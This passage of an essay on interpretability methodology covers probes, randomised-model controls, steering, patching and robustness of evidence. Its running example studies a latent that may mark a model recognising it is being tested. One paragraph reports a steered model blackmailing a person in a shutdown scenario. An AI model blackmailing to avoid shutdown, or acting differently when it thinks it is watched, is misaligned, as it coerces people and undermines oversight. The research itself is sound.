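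Comparison with randomised models changed the conclusion about BERT. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised versions. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better only at the middle layers. The other layers still contain information about grammar, but much of it was available from the tokens before BERT processed them.

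A third experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's representations of their names. The trained embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and they still accounted for about 38% after passing through randomised layers. By the end of the model, the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones, which supports the claim that the layers improve the model's representation of geography. But most of the information the probe used was already in the embeddings.

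Researchers can still choose questions and candidates that favour the explanation they prefer. The proposal only requires them to disclose this, so that readers can treat the choice as an assumption. It also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses for later tests.

### Which controls a finding needs

Each control removes something different, so the right one depends on the claim:

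| Control | What it removes | What a similar result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels of the examples | The link between examples and property | The search or probe is fitting chance differences |
| Replace token embeddings with fresh noise | The link between text and activations | The method finds patterns in noise |
| Randomise all the weights | Everything the model learned | The text or the architecture explains the result |
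| Randomise the layers but keep the embeddings | What the layers learned | The information was already in the embeddings |
| Fix part of an SAE at random values | What that part of the SAE learned | The score does not depend on that part |
| Hide the conditions from whoever labels or counts | The observer's expectations | Expectations do not explain the result |

A researcher who picks one latent out of thousands should at least shuffle her labels. If she claims that the model learned something, she should also repeat the analysis on a model with randomised weights, and if she claims that an SAE's directions are the model's own, she should compare the SAE with a random dictionary. Most of these controls take little compute because they don't require retraining the language model.

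Latent 8,102, for example, ranked first out of 16,000 for responding more to test prompts than to everyday ones, but some latent would have ranked first even if the researcher had sorted her prompts by tossing a coin. To check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, she can shuffle the labels 100 times, record the largest difference across all latents each time, and compare her result with those 100. Her difference will probably be larger, because test prompts contain different words from everyday ones. The latent may only be responding to those words, so this result would be weak evidence that the model recognises tests.

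Her probe sorted 93 of 100 new prompts correctly. A harder control is to train probes on randomised copies of the model. If they do about as well, the wording of the prompts alone could explain her result. This would not show that the model fails to recognise tests, because when the wording is enough to sort the prompts, a probe on a model that recognises tests can do little better than a probe on one that doesn't.

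She would learn more from prompts in which no single word gives the answer away. For example, each prompt could contain two dates that either agree or contradict each other, with every date appearing equally often in both groups. A linear probe should then do little better than chance on a randomised network, while a trained model might represent the contradiction. If her probe succeeds only on the trained model, she has found something the model learned to compute. She would still need to show that the model represents the contradiction as a sign of a test rather than as a typing error.

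## Interventions: whether causing a change escapes the problem

Controls can show that a result depends on what a model learned, but they test only what a researcher has recorded. She can also change the activations. When she added the direction of latent 8,102 to the model's activations on everyday requests, its answers became more cautious, as she expected from her label. If the direction were only an artefact of how she described the activations, it is hard to see why adding it would have the effect she expected.

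### The argument from manipulation

The philosopher Ian Hacking made a similar argument about physics in *Representing and Intervening* (1983), drawing on an experiment in which physicists looked for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge. To adjust the charge on a small ball of niobium, they sprayed it with electrons or positrons, the electron's positively charged counterparts. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". On this view, the best reason to believe in something unobservable is that people can use it to produce effects in something else.

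Hacking's argument supports the existence of electrons but not any particular theory of them, since physicists who disagree about what electrons are can use the same spray. A steering experiment could likewise show that a direction has real effects without showing that its label is correct.

But the comparison is imperfect, because physicists can't spray a ball with electrons unless electrons exist, whereas a researcher can add any vector of the right dimension to an activation, even one the model never produces by itself. If the model's behaviour changes, she knows that its later layers respond to that vector, but not yet whether they ever do so when nobody intervenes.

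### Observing and setting

A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down doesn't cause one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this distinction to interpretability using a "ladder" of three kinds of question that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised. Let *h* be an activation and *y* whether the model refuses a request. A researcher who only observes can find that

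*p*(*y* | *h*) ≠ *p*(*y*)

which means that knowing the activation helps her predict refusals. The activation might not cause them, because both could depend on something that an earlier layer detects. If she sets the activation to a value *h̃* herself, she can find that

*p*(*y* | do(*h* := *h̃*)) ≠ *p*(*y*)

which means that the change she made affects how often the model refuses. The third kind of question is about a single case, such as whether a different activation would have made the model refuse one particular request that it granted. Although researchers can rerun that prompt exactly, they still have to decide what to hold fixed, and the answer for one prompt need not apply to others.

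Researchers call a property decodable if a probe can read it off a model's activations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a thought experiment in *Parasite Features* to show why a model need not use a decodable property. They imagine a language model with one extra neuron, which outputs −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, but has no outgoing connections. A probe could read gender off this neuron perfectly, although the neuron cannot affect the model's output. Changing the neuron's value would reveal this, because the model's output would stay the same.

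Published claims often blur these distinctions. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could lead readers to infer more than the method had shown. That figure depends on how they interpreted common verbs. For example, they counted "encodes" as a strong causal claim, but some researchers may use it to mean only that a probe can find the information.

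### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes part of an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. Inhibition, a related method, lowers a unit's strength. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two transcoder units that both seemed to stand for green. Similar texts activated them, they promoted similar tokens, and both were active when a prompt asked for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one of them changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other did not change the answer. The second unit was connected to units for writing colours as numerical codes. When the prompt asked for the code for green, inhibiting this unit changed the answer to the code for blue.

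Steering adds a multiple of a direction *v* to an activation:

*h̃* = *h* + α*v*

The researcher chooses the steering strength α. Anthropic steered Claude Haiku 4.5 with several units related to desperation, in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model generally recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. Steering made it blackmail the person with only one of the units.

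Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores one component's activation during this run, then substitutes it when the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

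The green and desperation examples show that an intervention can contradict a label, and they suggest that labels predict effects poorly. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking units and asked which unit in each group would change the answer to a given prompt. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most strongly activated each unit. The score improved to 0.355 when the model also saw the tokens that each unit promoted and the later units that each one connects to. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary, and ten groups is a small sample.

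### Choosing a direction and a strength

Even if steering works, the direction that a researcher used may not be the only one that would have worked. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many directions can have the same effect. For a small strength α, the change in the model's output scores is approximately α*Jv*, where the matrix *J* describes how the scores respond to small changes in the activation. If later layers ignore some direction *v*₀, so that *Jv*₀ = 0, then

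*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*

The vectors *v* and *v* + *v*₀ therefore have the same effect, and no test of the output can show which of them is the model's direction for honesty.

This proof is only approximate, and it becomes less accurate as α grows. It also requires a direction that has no effect on later layers for any prompt, although *J* differs from prompt to prompt.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two ways of finding a steering vector for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in two models. One vector was the average difference in activations between contrasting prompts, and the other was the direction along which the activations varied most. The two vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and +0.32, yet their measured effects never differed by more than about a quarter of the scores' spread. However, two vectors that both did almost nothing would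 also give similar scores. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions and still gave similar scores, which may mean that neither changed the sentiment much.

A stronger intervention makes an effect easier to see, but it also moves the activation further from those the model normally produces. An effect that appears only at high strength is therefore weak evidence about what the model does without intervention.

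### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers can patch a single direction instead of a whole component. If *a*_A and *a*_B are the activations from two runs and *v* has length 1, the patched activation is

*a*_B + (*v* · *a*_A − *v* · *a*_B)*v*

Patching along a direction *v* replaces run B's value along *v* with run A's and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a patch can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

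Their smallest example is a network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden units hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no effect on the output. With an input of 1 the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and with an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit from the second run into the first run gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

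But patching along an equal mix of the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first unit carries information about the input and the second affects the output, but in normal runs no information passes between them.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person John gives something to. The model identifies the correct next word, "Mary", using a signal about which of the two names came first. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction carrying the signal. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it has the effect expected under a proposed algorithm.

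The researchers measured how much each patch reduced the model's log-odds preference for the right name, and how often it made the model choose the wrong one. A reduction of 100% means the average preference has disappeared.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without the part the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
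| A learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Replacing the whole layer didn't weaken the preference, and most of the single direction's effect depended on a part of that direction that cannot influence the output on its own. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the patch created a pathway through the MLP rather than revealing an existing one. They regard the residual-stream direction as genuine.

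Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling this an illusion. They applied the same test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. When they removed the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, the patch kept only 20% of its effect and gave 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore classify this genuine direction as an illusion too.

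The 20% depends on a detail of the calculation. If the remaining part is rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the patch gives 5 again. But the supposedly illusory direction then also gives 5, because this network's output depends on only one direction. The test therefore can't be used to distinguish the two directions in this example. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer's axes would swap the roles of the two directions. They think the distinction is firmer in a language model, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

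The two sides also disagreed about how to judge the effect in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues count changed answers, and because 4.2% changed, they see the result as a failure to find anything. They point out that a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the log-odds without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had originally argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a single component can matter without changing the answer alone. In their data, the model's preference for the right name was usually strong. For a sentence with the average preference, a 46.7% reduction in log-odds would cut the odds from about 33:1 to about 6:1. That effect is real, but it doesn't show that the model uses the pathway.

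Wu and colleagues make a stronger point about another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts. DAS searches for a direction that makes the patch succeed, so the patch is almost certain to work on the training examples. It is informative only if it also works on examples that weren't used in the search.

### Many explanations for one small network

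A patch that works on new examples can still support incompatible explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A".

The network was small enough for the researchers to search it exhaustively for circuits, the parts of a network that connect inputs to outputs. They assumed that a correct explanation consists of logic gates, each with the value 0 or 1, and counted a circuit as perfect if it computed XOR without the rest of the network. They found 85 perfect circuits, and each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

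They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. A placement of these values in neurons counted as a perfect fit if swapping the values between runs always changed the network's output as the algorithm predicted. The search found 159 perfect fits in total, including some for each algorithm, so interventions could not show which algorithm the network used.

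These totals overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation. Several explanations could also be true at once if the network computes its answer in more than one way. But as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, with no clear further reduction beyond four functions.

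Nobody has counted the competing explanations for a large language model's behavior. Méloux and colleagues note that people who want only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But a company that wants to know which reasoning led its model to act does need to choose between the explanations.

### Why the maps need a restriction

The XOR search matched an algorithm's values to groups of neurons. DAS allows more freedom. It first uses an invertible function, called an alignment map, to rewrite an activation in new coordinates. The researcher then swaps some of these coordinates between two runs, converts the result back to an activation and checks whether the output matches the algorithm's. If it always does, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network.

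Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes empty if the map can be any invertible function. Any network then matches any algorithm for its task under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activation at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
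4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption lets a sufficiently complex map identify the input from the activation. The third lets the map convert the exchanged coordinates into an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm requires. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs.

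In practice, the maps can succeed even without the last assumption. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested Pythia models on completing sentences with the right name. Nonlinear maps reached 100% agreement with a proposed algorithm even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. The nonlinear maps also worked on new sentences, unless they contained names that had not occurred in training. Testing on new kinds of examples can expose some bad maps, although the theorem doesn't show how different the examples must be.

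A researcher has to restrict the maps she allows between the model's internal states and the algorithm's variables, because a test that any algorithm passes cannot support one algorithm over another. If she allows only linear maps, the test can fail, so a match is stronger evidence. But she then assumes that the model stores the variables linearly, and she may reject a correct algorithm if the model stores them another way. As with probes, researchers have no agreed way to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy.

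Some evidence supports the linear restriction. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers had found nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks, but knew of no pretrained large language model that represented a variable with a causal role nonlinearly. This evidence is weakened by the fact that researchers who search mostly with linear maps are unlikely to find an exception.

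A linear map can also be too permissive. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained one on Pythia 1B to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, yet swapping the "gender" coordinate between sentences shifted the model towards "is" or "are" as intended. The map had combined a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects with another that changes the verb. The researchers call the result a parasite feature, and prove that linear maps can produce one whenever a model has two suitable directions, even if they are unrelated.

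Their other example could have misled a researcher because the proposed algorithm was plausible. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the team found a coordinate that seemed to represent the carry, since setting it to "no carry" tended to change the answer from 91 to 81. But when they ablated the two dimensions that the map used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before. Other components may have compensated for the loss, but the simpler explanation is that the model didn't need those dimensions to add.

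Sutter, Yao and colleagues also compared these cases with real agreement between subject and verb, where the direction that separated singular from plural subjects could also change the verb. In the two parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the output. Researchers can check for this difference, but the conclusion about gender still relied on knowing English grammar. They have no comparable rules for deciding which connections make no sense for a concept such as deception.

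### What a successful intervention leaves open

The researcher who steers with latent 8,102 has shown that adding its direction at layer 20, at the strength she chose, makes the model more cautious on the requests she tested. If random vectors of the same length don't have this effect, then the effect depends on the direction. Joshi and colleagues describe such a result as finding a "control handle", which need not be a variable the model itself uses.

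She can ablate the direction on prompts that look like tests to find out whether the model relies on it. If the model becomes less cautious, the direction probably contributes to its caution there. If nothing changes, the model may not use the direction, or another component may have taken over. She can also patch in values that the latent takes on real test prompts, so she doesn't have to choose a strength. But the rest of the activation comes from another prompt, so the model might never produce the patched activation on its own.

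None of these experiments shows which label is correct. "The user is testing me" and "this request is dangerous" both predict more caution, so the change in behaviour doesn't favour either one. A researcher would have to steer the model in a situation where the labels predict different behaviour, for example while it answers a harmless question and guesses why the user asked. If the model starts to mention examiners but not dangers, that supports the first label, though "exam question" would fit just as well.

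## When several findings count as independent evidence

The researcher who labelled latent 8,102 "the user is testing me" now has three results that seem to support the label. The latent responds more strongly to test prompts than to everyday ones, her linear probe separates the two groups, and the model becomes more cautious when she adds the latent's direction. Together these results look stronger than any one of them, but how much stronger depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

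### Two meanings of independence

Philosophers use "independent" for two relations, one of which is between an observation and the theory it tests. Peter Kosso's *Observation* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts that all scientific observation may depend on theories, but says it need not depend on the theory being tested. If scientists rely on one theory to make an observation and use that observation to test another theory, the test need not be circular.

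A biologist who studies cells under a microscope relies on optics. Roush (2004), in *Testability and the Unity of Science*, expresses the independence of optics from cell biology as P(*L* | *C*) = P(*L*), where *C* is a claim about cells and *L* a claim about lenses. Learning that *C* is true does not change the probability of *L*, so the biologist's beliefs about cells give her no reason to trust or distrust the microscope.

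Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, use an example from Allan Franklin that fails this test. Someone uses a mercury thermometer to find out whether substances expand when heated. The thermometer works only if mercury expands when heated, so the measurement presupposes the hypothesis. The experimenter can avoid this circularity by checking the mercury thermometer against one that works differently.

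Whether an observation is independent in Kosso's sense therefore depends on the hypothesis. A researcher can't use an SAE to check the SAE's assumption that features are directions, but can use it to investigate whether any latent responds to tests, because the assumption doesn't settle that question.

According to Roush, Kosso divides a theory into the part that supports the observation and the part that benefits from it, and asks how far the truth of one depends on the truth of the other. Roush objects that this would make a unified theory of physics almost untestable, because it would have consequences for every instrument. Roush thinks objecting to unified theories on this ground confuses a factual connection between theory and instrument with a dependence in scientists' reasons for trusting the instrument. The distinction is useful for Natural Language Autoencoders, where the network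 that describes an activation starts as a copy of the model under study. Although the instrument and its object are closely connected, a researcher can still ask whether her reasons for trusting a description assume that it is true.

The other relation is between two results. Results *E*₁ and *E*₂ are independent given a hypothesis *H* if

P(*E*₁ and *E*₂ | *H*) = P(*E*₁ | *H*) × P(*E*₂ | *H*)

and the same equation holds when *H* is false. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, call this conditional probabilistic independence, and also require that each result supports *H* by itself. The condition "given *H*" is necessary because two good sources will usually agree. A newspaper and a radio station both report the correct score of a baseball game, so one report makes the other more likely. Once we know the score, however, the newspaper's report tells us nothing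 more about what the radio station will say.

If both equations hold, the researcher can multiply the two likelihood ratios, each of the form P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*). Two results that each multiply the odds of *H* by 4 together multiply them by 16.

Two results can meet Kosso's condition without meeting this one. Researchers can use two SAEs trained from different seeds to check whether the model recognises when it is being tested, without presupposing that it does. But a flaw in the SAEs' shared training objective could skew both results.

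### Why agreement can be convincing

In *Microscopes*, a chapter of *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking describes small dots, called dense bodies, that appear in blood platelets under a low-powered electron microscope. They could have been real structures or artefacts of the microscope. To find out which, the biologist Richard Skaer fixed slices of platelets to a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square and photographed them under an electron microscope. He then treated the slices with a fluorescent stain, found the same squares under a light microscope, and saw the dots in the same arrangement.

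An electron microscope of this kind forms an image from electrons that pass through the specimen, while a fluorescence microscope collects light that the specimen re-emits. Hacking calls these "essentially unrelated chunks of physics" and argues that it would be an absurd coincidence if both produced the same false pattern. Skaer had expected to prove the dots were artefacts, but changed his mind within five minutes of looking at the finished photographs.

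Hacking stresses that nobody needed to know what the dense bodies were. The agreement showed that the platelets contained some structure at those places, and biologists needed biochemistry to find out more. Similarly, when an SAE and a probe pick out the same direction, their agreement does not determine how that direction should be labeled.

The grid provides a further check. Manufacturers draw it in ink at a large size, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. People therefore know what the grid should look like, and they see the same letters through many kinds of microscope. The Othello board gave interpretability researchers a comparable check.

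Other philosophers have drawn a general principle from such cases. William Wimsatt set out its main elements in 1981, and Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen credit him with identifying questions that philosophers still discuss, including when agreement has evidential value. He called the practice robustness analysis, a term that covers both triangulating between observations and checking whether a model's implications hold when the model is changed.

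Sylvia Culp used agreement between techniques to answer a sceptical argument about experiments. According to this argument, good evidence comes from techniques that work, but scientists can recognise such techniques only by the good evidence they produce. Culp replied that scientists break this circle when several techniques give the same result. She added that the techniques "must not all use the same theoretical presuppositions" in interpreting the raw data.

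### How much a second result adds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how important Culp's condition is. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a model recognises tests, with a prior probability of 0.1. If a method's assumptions hold, it gives "yes" with probability 0.9 when *H* is true and 0.1 when *H* is false. If they fail, it gives "yes" half the time regardless of *H*. The assumptions hold with probability 0.8, so

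P("yes" | *H*) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

P("yes" | not *H*) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18

One "yes" multiplies the odds of *H* by 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 0.51:1, which is a probability of 0.34. If a second method's assumptions hold or fail independently of the first's, its "yes" multiplies the odds by 4.6 again, and the probability rises to 0.70.

Now suppose that both methods rely on the same assumption and always agree when it fails. Then

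P(two "yes" | *H*) = 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.748

P(two "yes" | not *H*) = 0.8 × 0.1² + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.108

Together the two results multiply the odds by only 6.9, which gives a probability of 0.43. The table extends the calculation to more methods and to a case where the researcher has established that the shared assumption holds.

| Results, all "yes" | Assumptions fail separately | One shared assumption | Shared assumption known to hold |
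|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.30 | over 0.99 |

When ten methods share an assumption, ten results in favour of *H* are weaker evidence than one. When *H* is true, a working method gives "no" one time in ten, so ten working methods would all give "yes" only about 35% of the time. Ten methods with a failed assumption would all give "yes" 50% of the time, so complete agreement is a sign that the assumption has failed.

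The last column shows that a researcher with two agreeing results may gain more by checking their shared assumption than by adding a third method that relies on it. *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* (Staley, 2004) helps explain why by distinguishing the strength of evidence, which is how well the data support the hypothesis, from its security. Security, as *Robustness and the Event Horizon Telescope* (2024) explains, is how well the claim to have evidence would survive if one of its assumptions failed. A second method can improve security by giving scientists reason to trust the first or by providing back-up evidence in case the first fails, but it provides little back-up if both would fail together.

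### When agreement misleads

In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists thought they had discovered a new structure in bacteria, the mesosome. Philip Fitz-James saw it with electron and light microscopes in bacteria preserved in several ways, and claimed to see it in living bacteria with a special stain. Biochemists later purified mesosomes from several species and tried to work out their function. Most scientists now think mesosomes are artefacts. According to Stegenga and Menon, Fitz-James's different kinds of evidence all relied on the same technique for preparing the samples. They therefore had a common weak point, unlike Hacking's microscopes.

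A conclusion can be true even when all the evidence for it shares a weak point. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty presented six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacteria into another. The evidence included the substance's chemical composition, its absorption of ultraviolet light and the effects of enzymes on it. Critics objected that every test used the same purified substance, which could have contained up to 5% protein undetected. If the protein caused the transformation, all six results would have been misleading. Biologists now accept that Avery's team was right, but doing several tests on the same substance did not resolve the critics' objection.

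Even when methods share no doubtful assumption, two results that each support a hypothesis separately can count against it together. Stegenga and Menon illustrate this with a murder case in which half the suspects are from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the suspects from La Jolla, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, but only 20% have both. Among the other suspects, 40% have both and the rest have neither. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, but the two together lower it to 33%.

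Stegenga and Menon use this case, which they admit is contrived, to show that separate instruments are not enough. They don't suggest that such cases are common. Conditional independence would rule out the problem, but scientists often can't tell whether they have it. Even when it holds, it guarantees only that a second result adds some support, which may be much less than defenders of robustness assume.

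Stegenga's earlier paper, *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), gives more practical objections. Scientists may have only one technique for a new subject, and when they have two, they may have calibrated the new one against the old. His main objection is that different methods usually disagree. For example, clinicians concluded from years of watching outbreaks that influenza spreads only by close contact, while other scientists concluded from mathematical models and animal experiments that it could also spread through the air. Advice to look for agreement doesn't help scientists decide what to believe in such a case. In the calculation above, one "yes" and one "no" would return the probability of *H* to 0.1.

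Stegenga also points out that different kinds of evidence may be hard to compare. A probe produces an accuracy score, automated labelling a phrase, and a steering experiment a measured change in behaviour. To treat all three as evidence for one hypothesis, a researcher needs assumptions about what result each method should give if the hypothesis is true.

This objection is less damaging when the methods test different things. For example, one team changed a model's sums by intervening on its supposed "carry" coordinate, but ablating the dimensions involved had little effect. Both results can be correct if the model responds to that coordinate without needing it. The team learned more from this disagreement than it would have from a third successful patch.

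### What interpretability methods share

Interpretability methods often have more in common than an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope do. The researcher got all three of her results at layer 20, and the latent and the probe both came from activations at the last token. If the model represents tests elsewhere, or only at earlier tokens, she could miss the representation with every method.

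She also assumed linearity each time, because latents, linear probes and steering vectors are all directions. Linear probes failed to read black and white in Othello-GPT. An SAE would not have been an independent check on that result, since it also looks for directions.

Findings can also share elements that are easier to overlook. If one language model labels the latents of two SAEs, it may make the same mistakes on both. If both SAEs were trained on the same corpus, they may both lack latents for things that are rare in it. If the labelling model is given passages only from that corpus, two labels may match only because of what those passages contain.

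The most serious overlap is usually the researcher's list of concepts. She chose tests as the concept to look for and sorted her prompts by it, so any method that compares the two groups can pick up whatever else distinguishes them. Stegenga and Menon discuss Jonah Schupbach's objection that even if *H* is false, some other hypothesis may explain both results. For example, if the model recognises only benchmark format, finding a latent that separates the prompts makes it more likely that a probe will separate them too, so the results are not independent given that *H* is false.

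Some shared assumptions are harmless. Stegenga and Menon note that two methods can safely both rely on wave optics, because physicists have confirmed it so well that its failure is not a realistic explanation for the methods' agreement. Every interpretability method assumes that the computer recorded the activations correctly, and this causes no problem. Assumptions about linearity and the choice of prompts are much more open to doubt.

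### Three pairs of findings

Two SAEs with different seeds differ only in their starting weights. For any other source of error, the researcher is close to the case shown in the table's column for one shared assumption, and adding more seeds won't help.

An SAE and a linear probe share fewer assumptions, since the probe has no sparsity penalty that could have created a matching direction. But the researcher used the same sorted prompts for both.

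The earlier calculation can represent this partial overlap. Suppose both methods assume that the prompts differ only in whether they are tests, and each method also makes one assumption of its own. If each assumption holds independently with probability 0.894, a method's two assumptions both hold with probability 0.8, as before. Two "yes" results then raise the probability of *H* to about 0.53, between the 0.43 for complete overlap and the 0.70 for none. She could reduce the overlap by choosing the latent on one set of prompts and training the probe on another, in which the tests look like casual messages and the everyday requests look like exam questions.

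The third pair is a probe and an intervention on the model's weights. Suppose she edits every set of weights that writes to the residual stream so that none can write along the probe's direction, then checks whether the model still treats test prompts more cautiously. The probe could succeed by reading information that the model never uses, but this would not make the edit change the model's behaviour. The edit could mislead her by damaging the model in general, but this would not affect the probe's accuracy on the original model. She can check for this damage by testing the edited model on unrelated tasks and by removing random directions for comparison.

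This pair therefore gives the best evidence of the three that the model uses the direction. It gives less evidence about the label, because she took the direction from the probe and measured its effect on the same kinds of prompt. An edit chosen without the probe, for example by finding which attention heads affect caution, would be more independent. Even then, she could not distinguish tests from format unless her prompts separated the two.

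### What physicists do when they need the theory

Physicists met a similar problem when they detected gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's general relativity predicts. On 14 September 2015, the LIGO observatory's two detectors, in Washington State and Louisiana, recorded a signal that physicists attribute to two merging black holes. A passing wave changes the length of a detector's arms by only about 10⁻¹⁸ metres, so the physicists had to find the signal in data that was mostly noise. They compared the data with many templates, the waveforms that general relativity predicts for such mergers. Someone could object that this search finds only what the theory already describes.

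Other programs searched without templates, by looking for bursts of extra power that appeared in both detectors at the same time. They found the same signal, though with less statistical confidence. Doboszewski and Elder argue that this removes the circularity, because it shows that the detection did not depend on the templates. The template search also supports the burst search, which is more prone to false alarms from loud noise. Physicists also subtracted the best-fitting signal and tested whether the remaining data looked like ordinary noise. A researcher could similarly train a probe on the part of each activation that her SAE fails to reconstruct, to see whether the dictionary has missed something relevant.

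Physicists had no such alternative when they calculated the masses and spins of the black holes. They needed a model of how a merger produces waves, and they took it from general relativity. If they then use these results to confirm what the theory predicts about mergers, they rely on the theory they are testing. Similarly, interpretability researchers can show in several ways that a model's activations differ between two groups of prompts, but they can't describe what the difference means without choosing a concept.

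Doboszewski and Elder identify five strategies for reducing this kind of dependence on theory. They discuss black holes, not neural networks, so applying the strategies to latent 8,102 is an extrapolation.

The independent evidence strategy is to study the same object by another method. Astronomers have estimated the mass of the black hole in the galaxy M87 from the movement of stars and gas around it, and also from images made by the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes. Physicists can't do this for a single black hole merger, because it leaves them only one signal. The researcher is better off because she can run her model again and also look for evidence outside it. For example, she could search its training data for documents that would have taught it to associate staged emergencies with tests. This evidence would not depend on linearity or on her choice of layer.

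Weakening means repeating a measurement under different assumptions and widening the error bars to cover all the results. The Event Horizon Telescope team made images with several programs, then blurred the sharper ones to match the least sharp. The researcher could vary the layer, the dictionary size and the prompts, and claim only what holds every time, perhaps that the model distinguishes contrived prompts from natural ones. She might have very little left to claim. Error bars wide enough to cover all of Noël's correlations, for example, would not even settle whether the correlation is positive or negative. Doboszewski and Elder reject weakening for LIGO's mass and spin estimates because the results would become uninformative.

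Scientists test explicit alternatives by working out what each rival theory predicts and comparing that with the data. Astronomers did this for wormholes and other exotic objects that might resemble the black hole in M87. The researcher could suppose that latent 8,102 tracks only format and work out how strongly it should then respond to casual tests and to everyday questions in benchmark format, much as Devbunova did for a probe. But she can only test rivals she has thought of.

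A search for generic effects can test rival explanations that nobody has described in detail. If the merging objects had a solid surface, which black holes lack, they should reflect some of the gravitational waves, whatever they are made of. Physicists have looked for these echoes and have found none so far. In the researcher's case, one broad class of rival explanations is that the latent responds to some surface property of the text. If any of these is right, the latent's activity should change when she alters that surface but keeps the purpose of the prompt. She could rewrite each test in another language, layout and tone. If the latent stopped responding, she would have reason to doubt her label, even without knowing which property mattered. However, the model might also have stopped recognising the prompt as a test.

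Parameterisation adds terms to a theory that are zero if the theory is right, and lets the data determine their size. Physicists have added such terms to the waveforms of general relativity. The researcher could do the same for the assumption that her property is linear, by training the probe

*p*(*x*) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b* + ε(*u* · *x*)²)

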